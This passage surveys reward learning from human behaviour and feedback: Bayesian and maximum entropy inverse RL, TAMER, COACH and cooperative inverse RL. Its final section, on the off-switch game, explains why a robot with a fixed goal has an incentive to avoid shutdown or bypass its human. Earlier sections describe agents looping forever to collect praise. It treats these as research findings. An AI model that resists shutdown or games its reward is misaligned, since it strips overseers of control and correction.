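A single mistake by the expert can leave Ng and Russell's first method with no informative reward, and Abbeel and Ng's learner copies the expert's mistakes. Two papers dealt with these problems by assuming that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, under which better options are more likely but worse ones still have some probability. A bad move then counts as weak evidence instead of a contradiction. The demonstrator chooses between single actions in the 2007 paper and between whole trajectories in the 2008 one.

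### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each observed action as evidence about the reward. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows the same policy throughout. Let Q*(s, a, R) be the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if the reward function is R. The probability of the action is

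P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b, R))

where the sum covers every action b available in that state. Since the policy never changes, the probabilities of separate actions multiply, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

In the earlier two-state example, one action always leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. An observer considers three pairs of rewards equally likely: (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with the first pair gains 1.8 by going to state 2 instead of state 1, and does so 86% of the time. Agents with the other two pairs go to state 2 50% and 14% of the time, respectively. After five moves to state 2, the pair (−1, 1) has a posterior probability of 94%. If the sixth move is to state 1, this probability drops only to 81%.

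The denominator in the first formula depends on R, so it has to stay in the calculation, although Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant. Without it, (1, 1) would score higher than (−1, 1) because it gives more reward, even though it does not explain why the agent prefers state 2.

A designer can put knowledge about the task into the prior, P(R). Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range, since a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones. They also prove that if the expert is optimal and the observer has the complete policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards was therefore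 equivalent to assuming that small rewards are more likely.

Nobody can list every possible reward function, so the paper's algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from the posterior:

1. Start at a random point on a grid of reward functions and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random and check whether that policy is still the best one. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
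3. Move to the new point if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Repeat.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited points estimates the average reward function. The learner needs only this average to choose a policy, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore also has the highest average value.

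Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest permitted reward shrinks as the number of states grows. But with a fixed β, smaller rewards make the expert's choices more random, so the proof doesn't cover an expert who remains careful in a large environment.

The main experiment used random decision processes with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's reward estimates were much closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost much less value. The short-sighted expert made systematic errors that the likelihood does not describe, so the method tolerated at least some mismatch between its assumptions and the expert's behavior. In a second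 test, on simulated dungeon adventures, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than uniform and Gaussian priors.

All of these experts were programs. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers had still demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

### The least committed distribution

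In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) started from Abbeel and Ng's (2004) idea of matching feature expectations. They objected that many mixtures of behaviour match the same expectations, and that the 2004 paper gives no principled way to choose one.

Suppose a driver can choose between routes of 2, 3 and 4 miles, and her trips average 2.5 miles. She might take the 2-mile and 3-mile routes equally often and never take the 4-mile route, or she might take the 2-mile route three-quarters of the time and the 4-mile route otherwise. Both patterns match the average, but each implies a preference that the average does not support, such as never taking the 3-mile route.

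Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Let φ(ξ) be the feature totals along trajectory ξ. The problem is to maximise entropy while matching the demonstrated totals and keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. Each constraint gets a multiplier, w for the features and λ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero gives

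−log P(ξ) − 1 + w·φ(ξ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all trajectories. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to whole trajectories, and the multipliers w act as reward weights. In the example, the weight on distance is −0.83 per mile, and the driver takes the three routes on 62%, 27% and 12% of trips.

To find the weights, the method maximises the probability of the demonstrations. If φ̃ is the average of their feature totals, the average log probability is

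L(w) = w·φ̃ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ φ(ξ) exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), which is the average feature total that the model expects. So

∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ)

or demonstrated feature counts minus expected ones. With w = 0, the model gives the three routes equal probability and expects an average of 3 miles. The driver averaged 2.5, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight on distance should fall. At w = −0.5 the model expects 2.68 miles, which is still too high. The adjustments stop when the averages agree, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. If actions have certain outcomes, L has no misleading local peaks.

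A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road under the model.

### From 88 trips to a reward

Now suppose that another driver has two routes to work and takes the highway on 88 of 100 trips. Let the only feature be 1 for the highway and 0 for the back road. The model expects a highway share of 1 / (1 + exp(−w)), and this equals 0.88 when

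w = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99

At β = 1, the highway is therefore worth about 2 more than the back road. An observer who assumed that the driver always chose the better route would have to conclude that the two were equal, because she used both.

Abbeel and Ng's learner would copy the driver and take the back road on 12% of trips. A learner that has inferred the gap can take the highway every time, and it will do better than the driver who taught it if her 12 trips on the back road were mistakes.

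### Choosing turn by turn

Ziebart and colleagues use a map to show how their maximum entropy model differs from the 2007 model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road goes straight to B as route 3, while the other leads to a fork between routes 1 and 2. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the 2007 model, which assigns probabilities to actions, the two roads at the first junction have the same Q* because the best route along each is equally good. The driver therefore takes route 3 half the time and routes 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, so the 2007 model's probabilities change.

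This affects the inferred rewards. If a driver uses all three routes equally often, she takes the road to the fork on two trips out of three. The action-based model would infer a reward gap of log 2 ≈ 0.69 in favour of routes 1 and 2, when there is none. More generally, it gives too little probability to parts of the map with many branches, and may not give the best route the highest probability.

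But equal shares are sometimes less realistic. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in their last hundred metres, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, and the split of 50, 25 and 25 would be closer to the truth. Luce's rule has the same difficulty with the duplicate road.

### The Pittsburgh taxis

For their main test, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

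The reward had 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. All drivers shared one set of weights, and only the destination changed from trip to trip. To save time, the researchers compared each real route with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives, so they partly decided which routes counted as the drivers' options.

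Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route. The simplest baseline predicted the fastest route based on road speeds. Maximum margin planning fit weights that made the real route score clearly better than the alternatives. The comparison included two versions of the action-based model, one that predicted its most probable route and one that predicted the route that scored best under its learned weights.

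| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The differences were statistically significant, but the maximum entropy model beat its best rival by only about one percentage point on the distance measure and two on the trip measure. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all. The maximum entropy model had a clearer advantage in the probability it gave to the drivers' actual routes, whose geometric average was nearly three times that of the action-based model.

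The model could also predict a taxi's destination. A cab heading west has made an inefficient start if its destination is in the east, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of eastern destinations. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also predicted the driver's decision at the next intersection.

Some of the apparent noise in drivers' choices was probably due to missing information. The features left out the weather and the time of day, so a driver who avoided a road only at rush hour would have seemed inconsistent. Google Maps has since applied the general approach to 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this improved route quality by 16–24% and is the largest published application of IRL. The earlier taxi model correctly predicted nearly 80%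 of the distance, which Rawat and Rust misreport as nearly 80% of paths. It matched at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips.

### When actions have uncertain results

The Pittsburgh model treated every turn as certain to succeed. For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight, exp(w·φ(ξ)), by the probability of the outcomes along it. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can be very inaccurate when that is false.

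Suppose a commuter can take an ordinary road worth 0 or a shortcut worth 2 if it is clear and −4 if it is blocked. The shortcut is clear on half of all days, so it is worth −1 on average. The approximation gives the shortcut a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻⁴ ≈ 3.70 and the ordinary road a weight of 1. It therefore predicts that she will take the shortcut 79% of the time, as though she could partly choose whether it was clear.

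Gleave and Toyer trace this to the entropy being maximised. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes uncertainty about what the world does as well as about what the person does, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, counted only the uncertainty in each action, given what the person has seen so far. For an undiscounted task, this leads to a calculation that runs backwards from the end:

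Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state. The shortcut now has a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the commuter takes it 27% of the time. The same equations give the right answer for the three routes from A to B. The fork has two good continuations, so its V is log 2 higher than that of a single route, and the driver heads for it two times in three. When every outcome is certain, the 2008 and 2010 methods are equivalent.

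The 2010 paper tested the new version on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy attempts to hover as demonstrations, each 100 steps long. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the flawed attempts optimal. The optimal controller for the causal-entropy cost function was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The quadratic cost in this task guarantees that result.

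In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) rigorously derived the 2008 formula for random outcomes as the distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics that still matches the features. They also found that the published algorithm only approximated its gradients, and that exact gradients recovered rewards better.

In 2016, guided cost learning extended the maximum entropy approach to continuous robot control by replacing hand-chosen features with a neural network and estimating the sum over trajectories from samples. Generative adversarial imitation learning, from the same year, trains the learner to fool a neural network classifier, much as in Christiano's account of the 2004 method. Rawat and Rust warn that the resulting reward can fail when the environment changes.

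### Mistakes or unseen reasons

Economists have a different explanation for the driver's 12 trips on the back road. In their models of *dynamic discrete choice*, she always takes the better route, but the observer can't see part of its reward. Perhaps there were roadworks on the highway, or she had a parcel to drop off. If these hidden parts vary independently and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Rust developed such models in the 1980s, and he and Rawat show that causal-entropy IRL leads to nearly the same mathematics.

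If the 12 trips were mistakes, a machine that always takes the highway will improve on the driver, but if she had good reasons that the data do not record, the machine will do worse than she did on those days. She took the highway on 88% of trips in either case, so that figure cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Errors that repeat

Both explanations treat the irregularities as independent from one choice to the next, but many human errors are correlated. For example, a student may want to write an essay but put it off every evening. If starting is worth 1 more to her than waiting, the noise model with β = 1 gives each delay a probability of 27%, and ten in a row a probability of about two in a million. If she instead preferred waiting by the same amount, ten delays would be about 22,000 times more likely. An observer using this model therefore becomes more confident with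 each delay that she prefers waiting, which is wrong.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. They instead include the error in the model of the human and infer it together with the preferences.

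One such error is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person values a reward d days away at its amount divided by 1 + kd. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Evans and colleagues apply this to people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer, so her route would be inefficient if she had wanted doughnuts all along, but it makes sense if she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer's model allows for both types of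 person and for different rewards, beliefs, strengths of discounting and levels of noise.

In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges shown the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This supports the idea that people do not simply count choices, but it is weak evidence that they infer a preference for the café, because the margin includes an even split.

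False beliefs create a similar problem. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks without telling them what the walker knew, people cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The fuller model also rated these explanations higher. It allows for more kinds of error, but a short walk often fits several of them, and the inferred preference then depends heavily on the prior.

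Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan badly or hold false beliefs. They cite one success, in which economists inferred what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. The economists could do this because they could reasonably assume the reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

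## Learning from a trainer's praise and criticism (Knox and Stone, 2009)

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task. Many people who could not fly a helicopter, or steer every joint of a robot at once, can still tell whether an agent is doing it well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed a way for agents to learn from these people's judgments. In its framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent receives no other reward.

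### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone assume that the feedback depends on the state and the action through an unknown function H(s, a). The agent fits a model of this function, Ĥ, by ordinary supervised learning. After each press, it compares the value of the press, such as +1 or −1, with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to shrink the error. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

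a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, TAMER considers only the current action (equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0) because the trainer has already looked ahead. For example, a chess coach who approves of a quiet pawn move is thinking of the position it will lead to ten moves later. A press is therefore more like the Q* of Bayesian IRL, which values an action by everything that follows, than a reward for the current state. An agent that added up such presses would count the same consequences several times.

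Errors in the size of the model's predictions of H don't change the policy as long as the model ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would. In many tasks the agent also doesn't need to experiment at random, because the trainer criticises a bad action until the model's prediction for it falls below the prediction for another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

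In fast tasks, the agent has already taken more steps by the time the trainer reacts. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for each press among recent steps, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. In the mountain car task, which Ng and Russell had also used, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts so quickly. The step before it, from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, covers 0.1 of the 0.4 seconds in the window and gets 25%. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages the features of these steps using the same weights, then updates the model once, with the press as the target for that average.

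### Tetris and the mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained mountain car agents. The trainers knew how the experimenters would score the task but not how the agent learned. The Tetris trainers did two practice runs before the one that counted, and Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. The other methods in the table learned from a programmed reward or score, and their results come from earlier publications.

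| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER needed by far the fewest games to reach a modest standard, although this count leaves out the trainers' practice games. It then stopped improving. Most trainers stopped giving feedback after the fifth game, saying they did not think they could teach the agent to play better.

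The mountain car experiment compared TAMER with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that received the task's usual reward of −1 per step. One version of Sarsa had settings tuned for the first 3 attempts and another for the first 20. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five attempts, after which they and the second version performed roughly equally. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions consistently, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second.

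Knox and Stone used simple models with hand-chosen features. A 2018 extension, Deep TAMER, used deep neural networks to learn tasks from pixels after short feedback sessions, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Praise collected in a loop

A simpler approach is to treat each press as ordinary reward and maximise the total. Several earlier projects did this, but all discounted future reward unusually heavily. Knox and Stone offered an explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012).

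Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to walk to a goal 19 steps away. She presses +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight there earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17.4

and then the episode ends. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns +1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 50.3

A robot that maximises this total will never arrive, much as the boat in the lagoon never finished its race. The trainer could give extra praise for reaching the goal, but that last press would have to be worth about 50 ordinary ones. With γ = 0, the robot compares 1 with 0 in each square and steps forward.

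The loop would earn almost nothing if the trainer also pressed −1 for every step back, but people tend to praise more than they criticise. Of 46 trainers whose records Knox and Stone examined, one gave equal amounts of praise and criticism and 45 gave more praise, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

To test the explanation, Knox and Stone took the feedback models from the 19 mountain car trainers and used each one as the reward function for a new learner. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 learners failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result, yet they collected more predicted praise than learners with γ = 0. However, the trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents live in a maze of 30 squares, each with one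 of five discount factors. The agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback gave net praise for at least one loop. One person training an agent with γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) studied how people teach. In two experiments with a virtual animal, people gave feedback as though the learner would take it as a comment on the action, not as a reward to maximise.

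### Learning with a longer horizon

An agent that ignores the future can use a model of immediate praise to choose actions in familiar states, but the model may contain no information about the goal. It therefore may not work in new circumstances, and avoiding this problem was one of Russell's reasons for learning a reward.

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed the incentive to loop by sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, where it could earn more praise, instead of ending the episode. In the example above, walking to the goal again and again would earn 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, twice as much as stepping back and forth. More generally, a uniform excess of praise does no harm in a task that never ends, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

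With this change, trainers were about equally successful at every discount factor below 1, but the far-sighted agents had learned more. When Knox and Stone blocked the shortest path in the maze, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, and none with lower values. When they started the γ = 0.99 agents from squares off the usual path, 18 of the 19 reached the goal every time. Some of these agents may have visited those squares in training, which would have made the test easier.

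The method recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried a search that concentrated on states near the agent, as most practical algorithms do. With this search, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. All values started at zero and praise raised the values of squares the agent had visited, so those squares looked better than unexplored ones.

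### Feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a judgment of an action in a state, regardless of what the agent usually does there. So does *Policy Shaping* (2013), which treats feedback as a direct but fallible label on the policy. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a model that could be updated continually. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this suspicion and based a different algorithm on it.

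The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback the three groups gave on its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

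People who had seen a bad dog gave the same step an average score of +9.8, while those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8. People who had seen the alright dog all along gave it −18.3. A fixed function H(s, a) cannot produce both praise and criticism for the same step.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action under the agent's current policy π:

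A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state under π, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following π. Suppose going through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. For a dog that almost always goes through the green squares, V is about 0 and the detour earns +5. Once the dog always takes the detour, V is 5 and the detour earns 0. If the dog later learns the best route, V is 10 and returning to the detour earns −5.

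The advantage in a state always averages to zero over the agent's own choices, so a trainer who gave feedback this way would stop rewarding any loop once it became a habit. The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The formula predicts that people who had only seen the alright dog would give about 0 for its usual detour, but they criticised it.

The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not model the trainer at all. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f for the feedback and α for the size of each adjustment, the update is

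θ ← θ + α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that increases the probability of action *a*. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. A trainer has to estimate the advantage by watching what the agent does.

In a demonstration, one of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that required combining earlier lessons. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer first praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but praising it once then made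 it drive forward. TAMER's model had come to predict more praise than that for staying still, so the update lowered its prediction below the one for driving. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The comparison was informal, though, and the trainer deliberately used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

Later work found weaknesses in COACH too. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it could behave suboptimally with each of three kinds of feedback: ordinary rewards, judgements of whether an action is right, and advantages. They proved that a modified version converges in each case.

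### Scores from many people

Recent experiments confirm that people's scores are inconsistent but still contain enough information to train an agent. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed live scores from 50 people who each watched agents learn three visual games for 5 or 10 minutes. Clips that looked almost identical often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing expectations, since people may praise exploration early on and later demand progress. Their explanation fits the dog experiment, but tiredness and lapses of attention could have the same effect.

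They therefore compared scores only within windows of about five seconds, when a person's standard has had little time to change. Each window of 10 scores yields 45 comparisons, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as ties. When the scores came from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, a reward model trained on these comparisons beat one trained on the raw scores in all three games. With scores from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game. The best method trained a separate model for each person and combined the models' predictions for each pair of clips by vote. In two of the games, its agents outperformed agents trained with a detailed reward written by experts.

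Another response is to teach the trainers. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface that shows the ideal reward next to the one a trainer has just given, so that trainers can learn to correct their rewards.

Ratings given after watching a whole clip also vary. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots using as many grades as they liked. They used between 4 and 12, and often gave different grades to clips with similar programmed scores. The paper's method uses the order of the grades but not their size. It draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the grades. Agents trained on these rewards learned faster and scored higher than those trained with an earlier rating method, and did almost as well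 as those trained on simulated ratings with no human inconsistency.

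## A human and a robot with one shared objective (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016)

In the virtual dog experiment, people adjusted their feedback to how much they thought the dog already knew. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot account for these adjustments because it assumes that people behave as if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption rules out most useful teaching. A person teaches a robot poorly if she makes coffee as efficiently as possible while it watches. She should instead explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot should be able to ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A simpler problem is that a robot will try to get coffee for itself, instead of making it for the person, if it infers her reward and adopts it as its own.

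*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Alan Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model of digital assistants in 2014, but they treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant. Recent papers usually use the name *assistance games*, which, according to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, avoids confusion with another meaning of "cooperative" in game theory.

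### The game and its reduction to beliefs

A CIRL game consists of

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. The states S, transition function T and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP, except that the next state depends on both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, which here represents whatever the robot does not know about the reward, such as the feature weights w. R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players receive, and P₀ is the initial probability distribution over states and θ.

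The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step they observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. The definition doesn't require teaching or learning, but both can increase that total because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both players.

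Games between partners with different information are usually extremely hard to solve, and the general algorithms can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only secret. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and acts. The coordinator sees the action and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

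b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a^H | s, b, θ)

The game is now a problem for a single agent, the coordinator, who cannot see the whole state. This makes it a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior b, which they call its *belief*.

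The reduced problem can still be very large. If θ has ten possible values and the human has three actions, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for her at every step. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can program a human to follow such rules, although the solutions might help to train people as teachers.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's central example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

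A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. As in Bayesian IRL, the robot should act on the mean. With θ at 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes staples. If it instead sees one of each, it takes θ to be 0.5 and makes the mixed batch.

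Now suppose that θ is really 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ) and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot learns that she behaves this way, its best replies stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

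The example proves that a person who acts optimally on her own can be a poor teacher, even for a robot that expects her to act that way. But the average loss in this example is small. Teaching helps for only 11% of the possible values of θ, and it raises the total, averaged over all values, from 69 to 69.27.

### Plain and instructive demonstrations

The grid experiment tests teaching on a larger task. During the first half of the game, the human moves around a grid while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 bell-shaped features, and the robot estimates the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

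Computing the best lesson exactly was too expensive, so the researchers used an approximation. The demonstrator picks the trajectory ξ that maximises

w·φ(ξ) − η‖φ_w − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the trajectory. In the second, φ_w is the list of feature totals the robot would expect from someone with weights w, so the term penalizes trajectories that would suggest other weights. The number η sets the size of this penalty.

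In the paper's example, the plain demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. In tests with 500 randomly drawn rewards for each number of features, instructive demonstrations led to better estimates of the reward and less lost reward in the robot's half of the game. They worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expected random behaviour would learn nothing, while one that expected perfection could not distinguish between rewards that had the same best path.

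The demonstrators were programs that were given the true weights and the robot's algorithm, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people teach. People do sometimes adapt to a machine that learns from them. Hadfield-Menell told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021) that some users of recommender systems avoid clicking on an item so they will not see more like it.

He also warned that a robot could misread a person who communicates her goals in code. In a maze where moving carries no penalty, she could use left and right as binary digits to spell out a reward function of any complexity. If the robot decodes her moves with a slightly different code, its behaviour could be arbitrarily wrong, and it might even minimise the reward she wants maximised. She would convey less by simply trying to solve the maze, but the robot would then need to assume only that people do roughly what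 they want to do.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small CIRL game to study when uncertainty about the reward would change this.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it does not know U. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case she either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

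Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ, the gain from waiting, is 4. The robot gains from the off switch because the human uses it only when the action would do harm. If she pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.

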